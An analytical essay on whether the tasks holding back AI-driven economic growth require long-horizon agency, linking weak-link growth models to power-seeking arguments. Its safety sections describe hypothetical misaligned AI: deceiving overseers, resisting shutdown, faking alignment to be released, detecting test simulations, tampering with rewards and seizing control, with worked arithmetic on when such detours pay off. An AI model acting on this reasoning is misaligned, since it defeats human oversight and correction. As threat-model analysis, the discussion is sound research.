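# Do the Tasks That Hold Back AI-Driven Growth Require Long-Horizon Agency?

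## What the question is: hard-to-automate work and dangerous agency

Artificial intelligence (AI) could raise economic growth greatly, but how much depends partly on the work it does badly. An economy needs many kinds of work at once, so if machines do most of it quickly and cheaply while people do the rest at the old speed, the slower work limits how fast output can grow. Economists therefore want to know which work will stay hard to automate. The usual candidates are judgment, coordination (getting several workers to produce more together than they would apart), planning when nobody knows the steps in advance, and physical dexterity.

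AI safety researchers, who study how AI systems might cause serious harm, look at some of the same abilities. Many of them worry about systems that pursue goals over long periods, understand their own position in the world and turn out to have the wrong goals. This resembles part of the economists' list, since an AI that could run a company for several years would seem to need goals, plans and a good grasp of its surroundings. If growth depends on systems like that, the growth and the danger will arrive together, but they may not if growth depends on better robot hands or cheaper ways to check finished work.

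### Tasks, bottlenecks and residual tasks

Economists who study automation divide work into tasks instead of jobs. A task is one kind of work that goes into making something, such as laying pipe or checking invoices. Automation means producers start using machines for a task people used to do. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat tasks as broad and permanent. Farmers, for example, have always had to till the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, writes the amount of a task done as X = L + Q/α, where L is human labour, Q is computing power, and α is the computing power it takes to replace one unit of labour. For a task that no machine can do, α is infinite.

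Suppose a hospital adds a new wing, and the project takes four years from the first drawings to the first patients. Pipefitters need dexterity to run oxygen lines through cramped ceilings. Someone with experience has to judge from the drawings whether nurses will be able to work in the rooms. A site manager has to coordinate the electricians, plumbers and ceiling fitters so that they can work around one another. A project director has to keep re-planning for four years, as a supplier goes bankrupt, the budget shrinks or the safety rules change. This planning is open-ended because no one could have written the final plan at the start.

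If AI takes over the accounts, the tender documents and the letters to suppliers, the hospital saves money, but the wing still cannot open until the oxygen lines are installed.

A bottleneck task is one that is essential to output, so slow improvement in it holds back the total. Jones and Tonetti call such tasks "weak links". In their model, total output can't exceed the output of the scarcest task, even with an infinite supply of every other task. In *The Great Inflection?* (2023), a debate with Besiroglu, the economist Matt Clancy compares the economy to an assembly line that moves at the speed of its slowest worker. He adds that workers can retrain, so when machines take half the tasks, twice as many people can work on each remaining one, and the whole job takes half the time. A bottleneck can therefore limit growth without stopping it.

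Restrepo sets a stricter test. He calls work a bottleneck if output cannot grow without limit unless the amount of that work, or the value of one more unit of it, also grows without limit. He calls all other work supplementary. His examples of likely bottlenecks include producing energy, feeding and sheltering people, advancing science, decision making and logistics. His examples of supplementary work include crafts, hospitality, customer support and the work of judges. He offers these only as illustrations, because the boundary depends on what people will want in the future.

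Residual tasks are the tasks people still do after AI has taken over the rest. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of matrix inversion, which computers do very quickly, though people still decide which matrix to invert. Residual tasks need not be bottlenecks, and bottlenecks need not be residual tasks. Producing energy would stay essential even if machines did all of it, but adding machines could then fix any shortage. A volunteer may always greet visitors at the hospital door, but the wing could open without one. The tasks that matter for growth are those that are both residual and bottlenecks.

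Clancy suspects that there are "a billion little bottlenecks", which matter more together than singly. Most jobs involve doing something in the physical world. Many have left no written record for a machine to learn from, so a robot might have to learn at the pace of a human apprentice. Audiences go to live concerts although they could listen to better recordings. Professions require licences, and new drugs require trials. Some items on his list, such as the time crops take to grow and diseases take to progress, are hardly tasks at all. The hospital's concrete also needs time to cure. Delays like these can slow growth considerably, but greater agency would do little to help an AI system overcome them.

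*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes verification as another candidate for the last weak link. Verification means checking that finished work is correct and is what the customer wanted. On this account, if AI did 99% of the work, the essential 1% of human oversight would still limit output. In the hospital wing, verification would be the engineer's sign-off on the oxygen supply.

### What "long-horizon" can mean

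People often say AI still lacks "long-horizon" ability. The phrase comes from research on AI agents, systems that take many actions in a row towards some result. It covers at least three different things, and the economic question and the safety question depend on different ones.

Task length is the number of hours a task takes a skilled human. The jobs in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), a test made up of real freelance projects, took professionals 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5 hours and some jobs above 100. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses the same measure for its "time horizon", the task length at which a model succeeds half the time.

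Other researchers count steps. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, define a task's horizon as the number of decisions or actions it requires in sequence. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) counts only the fewest actions that would do the job, because an agent that spends 50 actions on a simple task, failing repeatedly at one part, has not done a long task. The number of steps can also be a poor guide to the stakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes. Only two of them changed anything outside the run, when the agent renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. Human hours have the advantage of not increasing when an agent blunders, and they are closer to what an employer pays for.

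Feedback delay is the time before it becomes clear whether a piece of work or a decision was good. In the 1950s, Elliott Jaques, a consultant to the British firm Glacier Metals, proposed a related measure of the responsibility in a job, which he called the time-span of discretion. It is how long the jobholder works before a superior checks the results. Laner, Grossman and Baker (1969), in *Measurement of Responsibility*, tried the method in industrial plants around San Francisco Bay. They accept Jaques's evidence that time-spans rise with rank, and that people in quite different jobs with similar time-spans name similar pay as fair, but they regard it as a working hypothesis that discretion grows in proportion to the time without a check.

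One of their examples is a foreman who sends a new worker to buy a wrench. The foreman can specify the size, price, time and even the route, but an instruction removes the worker's discretion only if somebody can check whether the worker followed it. Jaques's measure is a forerunner of feedback delay. The one difference is that his measure ends when the superior reviews the work, and the superior may review and approve it years before a mistake shows.

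Long tasks often have slow feedback, so task length and feedback delay are easy to confuse. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, notes that long tasks often provide only sparse, delayed feedback, such as a pass or a fail at the end, which makes it hard for a system in training to learn which of its actions helped. But a long job can also give feedback throughout, as when a plumber tests each section of pipe before starting the next. Feedback can also become faster while the work stays much the same. Tamay Besiroglu, Clancy's opponent in their debate, suggests launching tens or hundreds of rockets at nearly the same time instead of building one, watching it explode and trying again a year later. Clancy found several such proposals speculative, and this approach seems hard to apply to building hospital wings.

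Goal span is how far ahead, and across how many tasks, the system's own goals extend. Unlike task length and feedback delay, which describe the work, goal span describes the worker, human or machine, and cannot be determined from the work alone.

An animator with a clear brief may have 60 hours of work to do, but the client can compare the finished film with the brief in a few minutes, and the animator needs no aim that outlasts delivery. An investor may spend five minutes deciding whether to buy a stake in a company and wait ten years to learn whether that was wise. A machine advising the investor could still have an aim that ends once it has given its best estimate, because it can estimate what will happen in the distant future without having any aim for that future. Conversely, a help-desk assistant that answers each question in seconds and gets a rating from the customer at once could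 also have an aim of its own, such as remaining in service next year, and could slant thousands of short answers to serve it.

The table applies the same distinctions to the hospital wing, with rough guesses for the quantities.

| Work | Task length | Feedback delay | How far the worker's aim must reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animating a film to a clear brief | 60 hours | Days | Delivery |
| Deciding on an investment | Five minutes | Ten years | Perhaps no further than the answer |
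| Fitting a section of oxygen pipe | Half a day | Hours, until the pressure test | The section |
| Judging the drawings of a ward | Two days | Three years, until staff move in | Perhaps no further than the verdict |
| Getting the trades to work together | Two years of a manager's time | Days or weeks | Completion of the building |
| Re-planning the whole project | Four years of a director's time | Months or years | The opening of the wing |

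People also confuse memory with these properties. Chen and colleagues point out that a system can remember a user's preferences from one session to the next while doing only short, unrelated tasks. Memory makes a long goal span easier to sustain, but it does not supply the goal.

### Agency, strategic awareness and misalignment

Agency means choosing actions by their expected effect on a goal, and adjusting when obstacles arise. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses the term "agentic planning" for nearly the same thing, in which a system uses a model of the world to plan how to reach its objectives, then carries out its plans. His standard example is a person who wants to travel to another city, so they buy a ticket, check the departure time and get up early to pack. A thermostat does not qualify, but MuZero does, because it learns a model of a game such as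 chess and uses it to plan its moves. Writing an excellent business plan on request is not enough for a text generator to qualify, because it is not using the plan to choose its own actions.

In some respects this is a low bar. Carlsmith does not require long-term objectives, and he allows for a system that plans while it has a task and has no objectives between tasks. So a system can have agency with a very short goal span.

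The agency also doesn't have to belong to a single model. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive's long-term planning with several systems. One predicts how a plan would affect earnings, another generates plans that score well on that prediction, another predicts whether human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and another splits the plan into sub-tasks. None of them is trying to raise the company's earnings, but together they form a system that is. The same could happen on the hospital project if enough separate tools used one another's outputs.

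Strategic awareness means having a working model of one's own situation, including how gaining or losing power, resources or oversight would affect one's goals. To pass Carlsmith's test, a system must be able to say, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and it must use that knowledge when it plans. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, fails because it models only the game. A chatbot that can discuss its own shutdown meets only the first condition unless that knowledge also affects its plans.

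An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Ordinary failure does not count. Carlsmith gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market but loses it through a wrong prediction. Its designers did not intend the loss, but the system had the right objective. He compares misaligned behaviour to an employee stealing from the company rather than giving a bad presentation. On the hospital project, software that hides a delay from the board to keep its own role is misaligned, while software that misjudges how long the concrete takes to cure is only incompetent.

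### Comparing two lists

With these terms, the question becomes a comparison of two lists. The first is what an AI system would need to take over the residual bottleneck tasks: dexterity, judgment, coordination or planning, over whatever task lengths and feedback delays those tasks involve. The second is what the arguments about dangerous AI require, mainly agency, strategic awareness and goals that extend far enough into the future for extra power to be worth having, in a system capable enough for its behaviour to matter. Misalignment is on neither list because the work does not require it. The concern is what would follow if a system that could do the work were accidentally misaligned.

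The jobs involved in building the hospital wing may differ in how closely they resemble dangerous agency. A pipefitting robot needs fine control and good perception, but it presumably doesn't need to understand what its own shutdown would mean. Judging drawings takes knowledge of how wards run. Getting the trades to cooperate takes a model of what other people want and who can give them orders, which is already closer to strategic awareness. The project director's job comes closest to the risk list, because it includes winning money, authority and the board's support when conditions change. But even the director's goal can end when the wing opens.

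The lists might coincide. Every remaining bottleneck would then require a system with all the risky properties, and a government that held back such systems would also hold back most of the growth.

Hard-to-automate work and dangerous agency might partly overlap. Directing a project might require agency while fitting its pipes does not, and some of the work might require agency but not long-horizon goals. It would then matter a good deal how much output each kind of task holds back and how many of the risky properties the work requires.

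Growth might instead be limited mostly by dexterity, verification, permits and time, rather than by tasks that require long-horizon agency. Caution about agents would then slow growth very little. AI could still be unsafe, since companies might build risky systems for other reasons, and long before the last bottleneck was removed. Jones argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks from deliberate misuse, because damage to one link can do great harm, and an AI that was superhuman only at software engineering could already help someone hack the financial system.

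## Economic models: which missing capability limits growth

### The weak-link formula

The hospital wing could not open without its oxygen lines, however quickly AI wrote the letters to suppliers. Economists apply the same idea to a whole economy with a formula for total output, Y:

Y = 1 / (s₁/x₁ + s₂/x₂ + s₃/x₃ + …)

Y is output, which equals 1 today. Each s is a task's weight, its share of today's spending, so the weights add up to 1. Each x is the amount of that task the economy does, relative to today. If the economy does twice as much of every task, Y doubles. If it does unlimited amounts of a single task with a weight of 10%, that task's term drops to zero and Y rises to 1/0.9, a gain of about 11%. But if the economy stopped doing that task, its term would grow without limit and output would fall to zero.

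The formula above is a special case of the model in Jones and Tonetti, with the elasticity of substitution, σ, set to 0.5. σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At σ = 0, tasks combine in fixed proportions, like wheels and frames in bicycles, so extra output of one adds nothing on its own. At σ = 1 or above, unlimited output of any one task gives unlimited total output. When σ is between 0 and 1, unlimited output of tasks with a combined weight s multiplies total output by (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)). At σ = 0.5 the exponent is 1, so the multiplier is 1/(1 − s).

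Jones and Tonetti extend a 2019 model by Aghion, Jones and Jones, who treated AI as one more step in the automation of tasks and called the slow tasks bottlenecks. In the older model, machines never improve at the tasks they have taken over, and automation proceeds at a preset pace. Growth can still explode if AI automates all of the work of producing goods and new ideas. In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines keep improving, and this improvement drives automation.

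Their examples show how strong the weak-link effect is. Software makes up about 2% of US output, so unlimited software would raise output by only about 2%. Cognitive work that a person could do remotely on a computer makes up perhaps a third, and an unlimited amount of it would raise output by 50%. Spread over two decades, that would add more than two percentage points to annual growth, which is a lot by historical standards but far less than one might expect from unlimited cognitive work.

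To see what long-horizon planning might be worth, suppose AI can already do tasks with 85% of the weight, physical work makes up another 10%, and long-horizon planning the last 5%. These weights are invented. The table gives total output as a multiple of today's.

| What AI can do in unlimited amounts | Weight left to people | Output if workers stay where they are | Output if freed workers move to the remaining tasks |
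|---|---|---|---|
| The 85% only | 15% | 6.7 | 44 |
| The 85% and planning | 10% | 10 | 100 |
| The 85% and physical work | 5% | 20 | 400 |
| Everything | None | No limit | No limit |

The last column contains the squares of the figures beside it. If people started out spread across all the tasks in proportion to the weights, and then all moved into the remaining 15%, each of those tasks would have 6.7 times as many workers and produce 6.7 times as much. That gives 1/(0.15/6.7), or about 44. This assumes that an accountant can become a pipefitter or a project director without any loss of skill, and that there are enough tools and building sites for everyone. The real figure would probably lie between the two columns.

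With workers in place, adding planning to an AI that cannot do physical work raises output by half, from 6.7 to 10, while adding physical work instead triples it. The gain from long-horizon AI depends on the weight of the tasks that need it. If planning had a weight of 1% and AI could already do 89% of tasks by weight, adding planning would raise output by 10%. The gain also depends on which other tasks AI still cannot do. Once machines can do the physical work, planning is the last limit on output, and automating it removes that limit.

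An economy could also get much of the benefit in other ways. Better tools that let builders and pipefitters do twice as much would raise output from 6.7 to 10, the same as an unlimited AI planner would. An AI that helped human directors plan ten times as much, without replacing them, would raise output to 9.5.

### How well economists know the numbers

The gain from adding planning depends heavily on σ. In the example, if workers stay in place, adding planning raises output by 14% when σ is 0.25 and by 50% when σ is 0.5, and it more than triples output when σ is 0.75.

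Jones and Tonetti chose 0.5 partly because estimates of how easily firms replace workers with machines tend to be around that level. They also point to spending on computers. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would presumably have spent a growing share on it as it became cheaper. This is decent evidence that computing and the rest of the economy are complements, but only indirect evidence about planning and physical work, which might be easier or harder to substitute for each other.

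The history of automation is harder to measure. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each of several industries and judge, year by year, whether machines did them. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They estimate that if automation had stopped in 1950, all productivity growth since then would have disappeared. When they halve the rate of automation that ChatGPT reported, at least 45% of that growth still disappears. They warn that the paper is very preliminary and call its use of ChatGPT its weak link.

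They then use these figures to simulate the future. Growth speeds up slowly, with output per person only 4% above its old trend by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060. In one of three versions, people keep 3% of the tasks forever, and growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve. Growth explodes in the other two, one in which machines take over every task within a finite time and one in which the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. The three paths are almost the same for about 75 years. If this is right, it makes little difference to output this century whether the last few percent of tasks require long-horizon agency, because so many other tasks still hold the economy back.

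But the simulation continues a trend from 1950 to 2023, which AI may break. Even a one-off 25% rise in research productivity lifts the gain after 20 years from 4% to 22%. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) raises several other objections. In the model, new ideas improve machines at all tasks through a single shared stock of knowledge, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks. AI could also work as digital labour that grows much faster than the human workforce, and people and machines could do a bottleneck task together. The essay acknowledges that "it takes a model to beat a model" but does not include a rival model.

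The objection about research matters most for long-horizon agency. In the weak-link formula, the tasks that people still do take up a growing share of spending. Once AI has taken over the 85% in the example, planning rises from 5% of spending to a third, and physical work makes up the rest. A company that could sell an AI project director would then have a very large market, so planning's small share today is weak evidence that nobody will try to build one.

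### Bottlenecks in Restrepo's model

In the weak-link formula, every task is a bottleneck. Restrepo also allows for supplementary work, which need not expand as the economy grows. If long-horizon planning is supplementary, AI's inability to do it would not hold back growth. But decision making and logistics, both on his list of likely bottlenecks, involve at least some planning.

Restrepo assumes that computers will eventually be able to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, and that the supply of computing power will grow without limit. From these assumptions he proves that the economy automates all its bottlenecks. If only people did a bottleneck task, they could do only a fixed amount of it while everything else grew, so it would become more and more valuable until it was worth using computing power to do it. After that, output grows as fast as computing power.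 People can still earn wages, because their work saves computing power, but their share of total income falls towards zero.

He also assumes that computers can control the machinery needed for physical work, and that enough computing power can make up for the missing human touch in work such as therapy, where people might want a human being. Some of this work could stay with people because the computing power needed to automate it would be better used elsewhere. But his premises rule out any permanently missing capability.

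Moravec's paradox is the observation that movement and perception are easy for people but hard for machines, while the reverse is true of logic and arithmetic. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) changes Restrepo's premise about physical work by supposing that some physical bottlenecks cannot be automated with any amount of computing power. People then permanently keep a share of income equal to the weight of physical work.

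He combines cognitive and physical work with σ = 1, which limits growth less than the weak-link formula does. If each has a weight of one half, output grows by 10% a year indefinitely when computing power grows by 20% a year and physical work stays fixed. With σ = 0.5, the same fixed amount of physical work would cap output at twice today's level. So an economist who calls physical work a bottleneck could mean that it slows growth or that it stops it.

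Bara also gives dates for automation, with machines taking over cognitive work after about 12 years and physical work after about 92, but these dates deserve little trust. The example sets the world's computing capacity at 10²² operations per year, although the paper's introduction gives the same number per second. Using the per-second figure would bring the automation of physical work forward to about six years. The example also assumes only about 500,000 full-time workers, and a larger workforce would push the date back.

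None of these models identifies the capability that a bottleneck requires. Restrepo assigns each task the amount of computing power needed to do it. A task could need a lot of computing power because it requires fine control of a hand or because it requires four years of consistent planning, and the equations would be the same. Bara assumes that the bottleneck is physical work. Jones and Tonetti rank tasks by how much better machines are at them than people, without explaining why that advantage varies.

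Their examples of work that people may keep for decades include helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. Only the business deal seems to require much planning over months, and even there the negotiator's goal could end when both sides sign.

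### Coordination between workers

In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) of Google DeepMind ask why AI that does so well on tests of individual skill has changed the economy so little. They single out coordination, the ability to work well with others, and distinguish it from competence, which is skill at tasks such as coding or writing. A more competent workforce raises output per worker by the same proportion in a firm of any size, while coordination determines how output per worker changes as the firm grows.

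In their illustrative example, output per worker in a firm of m workers is

L × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(y − 1)

Here L is the firm's competence and y is the average coordination of its workers. The middle part is the gain from dividing up the work, which is large at first and then levels off. The last part combines two effects: workers build on what their colleagues have done, but they also have to split their attention among more colleagues. If y is below 1, the cost of splitting attention wins, and this part shrinks as the firm grows. The most productive size is the one at which the gain from hiring another worker has just run out:

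m* = 1.75/(1 − y) − 1

When y is 0.75, the value for the human specialists in the example, the best firm size is 6. It is between 16 and 17 when y is 0.9, and 174 when y is 0.99. Once y passes 1, there is no best size, because each new worker adds more to what colleagues can do than it takes from their attention, so output per worker keeps rising as the firm grows.

The example has six coders who write badly and six writers who code badly. Because a firm's competence depends heavily on its weaker skill, a coder alone has a competence of only 1.8, while an even mix of coders and writers has a competence of 5. Together they produce 165.3 units in two firms of six and 158.9 in a single firm of twelve. Adding two coordinators, who are bad at both coding and writing, raises the total to 182.0, in two firms of seven. The coordinators would rank last on a test of individual skill. Similarly, a site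 manager who gets electricians and ceiling fitters to work around one another might do just as badly on a test of wiring.

Imas and colleagues then let firms rent as many copies of an AI as they like. If the AI is as good at coordinating as the average person, the copies work best in groups of about seven. Making the AI better than any human at both coding and writing raises its output but does not change the group size. The outcome changes abruptly when y passes 1. In a market large enough to absorb the output, one giant firm made up of AI copies produces almost everything, and its cost per unit falls as it expands. In a small market, human firms survive and human specialists keep their jobs, but some human coordinators lose theirs because less human coordination is needed when the AI coordinates this well.

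The giant firm and the threshold both follow from the assumptions. Imas and colleagues describe their formula as "a little 'ad hoc'", and their more general model also assumes that a large firm's output grows as some power of its size. Once that power is above 1, larger firms have lower costs, so competition favours the largest. Nobody has yet measured y for a real AI system on this scale. The economists say that whether and when AI will cross the threshold is an empirical question, and that their scenarios are not forecasts. They also cite experiments in which groups of AI agents lose information when they hand work over, which suggests that current systems are well below 1.

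The example also leaves out some other limits on growth. It assumes that firms can rent any number of AI copies at a fixed price and that no task requires physical work. In practice, even a giant firm of perfectly coordinated AI copies would have to wait for someone to pour concrete. The model compares economies with different kinds of AI rather than following one economy over time, so it gives no growth rate.

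AI might improve coordination without having long-horizon goals. Imas and colleagues mention a better understanding of norms, cheaper communication and fewer conflicts of interest as ways to improve coordination. Copies of one AI model might do well on all three, because they can pass on their complete working notes and share one objective. Passing on notes requires little agency, but a shared objective is closer to what worries safety researchers. Thousands of copies that each work for an hour could together pursue an aim for years, much like the combination of systems that Carlsmith imagined running a company. The economic model combines all of this into a single number, y, so two systems with the same y could differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

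### Autonomous and non-autonomous AI

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) compares AI systems that work on their own with systems that only advise a person who does the work. In their model, people differ in how much they know, and each piece of work, such as answering a customer or drafting a contract, involves a problem that may be too hard for the person doing it. People who are stuck can ask someone more knowledgeable, but this uses up the expert's time. Firms therefore give routine work to less knowledgeable people and keep the most knowledgeable free for the problems others can't solve.

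In the model, AI turns computing power into any number of equally knowledgeable agents. Autonomous agents can do routine work or handle exceptions, while non-autonomous agents can only advise, because of either technical limits or regulation.

If autonomous AI knows about as much as the people who do routine work, the most knowledgeable people gain and the least knowledgeable lose. The AI competes with the least knowledgeable for work, and the best experts stop helping them and supervise AI agents instead. If autonomous AI knows as much as the experts, both groups gain, because the least knowledgeable can get expert help cheaply and the most knowledgeable can hand over their routine work. The least knowledgeable gain most from non-autonomous AI, which advises them without competing for their jobs, but total output is higher with autonomous AI.

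Ide and Talamàs conclude that regulation restricting AI autonomy would reduce inequality but also reduce output. The output result is almost built in, because an autonomous agent can do everything an adviser can and can also work alone, so an economy that uses it sensibly should not produce less. The theorem ranks the two cases but does not show whether a ban on autonomy would reduce output by 1% or 50%. The size would depend on the remaining bottlenecks and on the available computing power, which Ide and Talamàs assume is abundant compared with human time.

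Ide and Talamàs use existing studies to check who gains from AI, but their results seem to conflict. In some, AI assistants help the weakest workers most. In others, AI complements highly skilled workers and replaces less skilled ones. Ide and Talamàs suggest that the results differ because the first group of studies involves assistants and the second involves autonomous systems. This plausibly explains the pattern in wages and performance, but the studies don't test the claim about total output.

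Autonomy in this model also means less than long-horizon agency. Each piece of work has a difficulty but no length, and whether the answer was right is known immediately. An AI that handles a customer's complaint from start to finish and then forgets about it counts as fully autonomous. Much of the gain from autonomy might therefore be available from agents whose goals end with each task. If so, a rule against all autonomous agents would reduce output a lot, while a rule against only those with long goal spans might reduce it much less. The model cannot be used to test this because it has no variable for goal span.

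Its other large simplification is to rank all knowledge on one scale, so the more knowledgeable of two agents can solve everything the other can. *The Turing Valley* (2024) drops this assumption and gives people and machines different strengths. In one of its cases, a person's wage equals the chance that she can solve a problem the AI has failed to solve. Her wage then depends on which tasks the AI is bad at, whether those are planning over long periods or unblocking pipes.

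### Checking the work

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, the economists Catalini, Hui and Wu disagree with Restrepo about what is scarce. They think people will still be needed to check what the machines have done. For every task, they compare the cost of automating it with the cost of verifying the result. The cost of automation falls quickly as computing power becomes cheaper and data builds up. The cost of verification falls slowly, if at all, because it depends on people's time and experience and on how long the results take to appear.

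The two costs together define four kinds of work. The table uses the paper's names for them and examples from the hospital wing.

| | People can afford to check it | People cannot afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone: matching invoices to deliveries | Runaway risk zone: forecasting which wards the hospital will need in 20 years |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone: fitting a section of oxygen pipe | Pure tacit zone: calming an old quarrel between two trades |

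Catalini, Hui and Wu worry most about work that is cheap to automate but expensive to check, and they expect this to include a growing amount of long-running work by AI agents. Companies gain by automating such work, but somebody else may bear the cost if it is done badly. Measured output would rise, but some of it would be worthless or harmful, and nobody would know which parts. By contrast, they point out, the first popular AI products were chatbots, image generators and tools that write short pieces of code, where a person can check the result in seconds.

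They also expect the supply of good checkers to shrink. People learn to judge work by doing it, so if AI takes over junior jobs, fewer people will become experts. Experts may also train their own replacements by turning what they know into data. They also argue that if one AI checks another to make up for the shortage, the two would probably miss the same errors and make everyone too confident.

Much depends on this last argument, because if AI could check AI reliably, verification would be one more task that becomes cheap. Shared blind spots are a problem when the check is an opinion, such as whether a ward layout will suit its nurses. They matter much less when the result doesn't depend on the AI's beliefs, as with a pressure test on an oxygen pipe or a program that checks a mathematical proof line by line. It is unclear how much work can be checked in these ways, and *Some Simple Economics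 of AGI* mostly assumes that human time will remain the limit.

In the weak-link formula, verification would be one more task with its own weight. A fixed weight of 1% would cap output at a hundred times today's level if the checkers stayed in place. That would prevent an economic explosion but hardly restrict growth for many years. Verification would seriously limit ordinary growth only if its weight is already large or rises as AI agents take on longer work. Catalini, Hui and Wu predict that it will rise, because longer work is harder to check.

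A more capable long-horizon agent would do little to help with this. An AI project director might re-plan the hospital wing very well, but the board would still wait months or years to find out how good the plan was, and the more freedom the AI had, the more the board would need to check. Quicker feedback would help, as would good evidence that the AI's aims are the ones its users intended. Progress on misalignment would therefore raise output directly, by reducing how much people have to check.

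Catalini, Hui and Wu predict that the gap between the two costs will widen, based on assumptions about how fast each one falls. Companies could test this by recording the hours that staff spend producing and checking each kind of work, which many could easily do. If the checking time per piece of work falls as AI agents take on longer jobs, the prediction is wrong.

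## Arguments that useful AI must be agentic, and replies

Economists can model a machine that directs a hospital project without deciding whether the machine has goals, but AI safety researchers start with the goals. Many of them argue that a capable system with the wrong goals would have reason to seek power, and that companies will build capable systems with goals because valuable work requires them.

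### Which systems would seek power

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith identifies agentic planning, strategic awareness and advanced capability as three properties that together make power-seeking a serious threat. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some work that brings real power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. Carlsmith deliberately sets this bar low, so a system can pass it without matching people at everything, and he accepts that some systems that pass might not be very threatening.

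His example of harm without power-seeking is an AI that runs an electricity grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but its objective is faulty, and in certain storms it supplies only one. The fault could do a lot of damage, but engineers could find it and replace the system. The system would be much more dangerous if it hacked into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted the engineers who came to disconnect it.

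Carlsmith expects a system with all three properties and a faulty objective to tend towards the more dangerous behaviour by default, because money, computing power and staying switched on help with almost any objective, and a strategically aware planner could notice this. He calls this tendency instrumental convergence and presents it as an empirical claim. In one OpenAI experiment, teams of AI agents playing hide-and-seek in a simulated world learned to seize blocks and ramps and lock them in place, although they were rewarded only for hiding or for finding the hiders. This shows that agents can learn to use resources without being rewarded directly for taking them. But the world was very simple, and nobody trained the agents to leave the blocks alone, whereas a company presumably would train a commercial product not to seize resources.

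A common objection is that most people make plans and understand their own position without trying to amass power. Carlsmith replies that few people try to found a billion-dollar company, because the effort rarely succeeds, but most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. On this view, how much power a planner seeks depends on how hard the power is to get and how useful it would be to the planner.

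### Why a longer goal span gives more reason to seek power

A planner with a longer goal span has more time to use whatever it acquires. Suppose an AI working on the hospital wing could spend 10 days obtaining extra computing power, which would make it 5% faster from then on. These numbers are invented. If its aim ends after T days of work, the detour is worthwhile only if

(T − 10) × 1.05 > T

so T must be more than 210 days. A system with an aim that ends when it has fitted half a day's pipe would lose by the detour. A project director with an aim that reaches four years ahead, or about 1,000 working days, would gain nearly 40 days' work.

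The same reasoning applies to shutdown. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each day that someone will switch the system off, the pipefitter can expect to lose about 0.03% of its work and the director about 37%, so the director has far more to gain from disabling the switch or making itself hard to replace. A long goal span can also justify a short-term loss. Carlsmith's example is a system that tries to appear well aligned so that its developers will release it.

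These calculations show a motive, but a system might never act on it. The director could simply ask the board for more computing power. Taking it without permission becomes attractive only if the board would refuse, the system knows this, and nothing in its objective counts against deceiving the board. A short goal span doesn't guarantee safety. If the system could get the extra computing power in 10 minutes, the detour would be worthwhile for any aim that lasts more than three and a half hours, including the pipefitter's. Carlsmith makes the same point, that whether a goal span is short enough depends on how much a system can do in that time.

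Goal span is central to a 2024 proposal in *Science* by Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell. They want governments to regulate "long-term planning agents", which are algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer whichever plan best serves a given goal over a long period. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from the Berkeley research centre where Cohen was a fellow, quotes their main recommendation that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

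They propose a ban because they doubt that anyone could run a valid safety test. To find out whether a system would escape human control, testers have to give it a real or convincingly simulated chance to escape. In an interview with the Center for AI Policy, a US policy organisation, Cohen said that simulations would work until a system detected one, and that it would then behave well in order to get released.

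Cohen also explained in the interview why he expects capable agents to seek control. His argument concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent receives numerical rewards and learns which actions earn more. He assumes that the agent forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, gathers information when doing so is worthwhile, and doesn't rule out in advance that tampering with the source of its reward would benefit it. He also assumes that the agent would sacrifice fairly little by experimenting with tampering, and that a takeover is possible. Such an agent would probably seize control of its reward and set it to the maximum. Only an interruption could then reduce its reward, and the chance of one would never fall to zero, so the agent would keep using energy to make interruptions less likely.

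This last step requires an agent that cares about rewards far into the future. Cohen has proposed a design without that feature, in which the agent works in a sealed room with one person and cares only about the reward it receives before the door opens. It might understand how its advice will affect the world outside, but those effects could not change its reward. Cohen concedes that such an agent could not interact with the economy at high frequency. The design might suit an AI that judges ward drawings, but it would poorly suit one that has to answer electricians all day.

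Cohen grants that some long-term planning agents would be harmless or even "magnificent", but he says nobody knows how to build them reliably. His definition may cover more than the danger he describes. Read literally, it could include a system that compares four-year building plans on request and has no aim beyond answering. A ban that broad would rule out some of the safer ways to get long-term planning from AI.

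### Why companies might build them anyway

Carlsmith thinks the strongest reason to expect strategically aware planners is that they would be useful. Selling products, running experiments and winning elections all involve choosing actions for their expected results, often with little room for trial and error. Strategic awareness helps a system understand what is going on and deal with people. Carlsmith describes the work people want from AI as full of "strategically-aware agentic planning shaped holes", and he thinks leaving them unfilled would substantially limit what AI could do.

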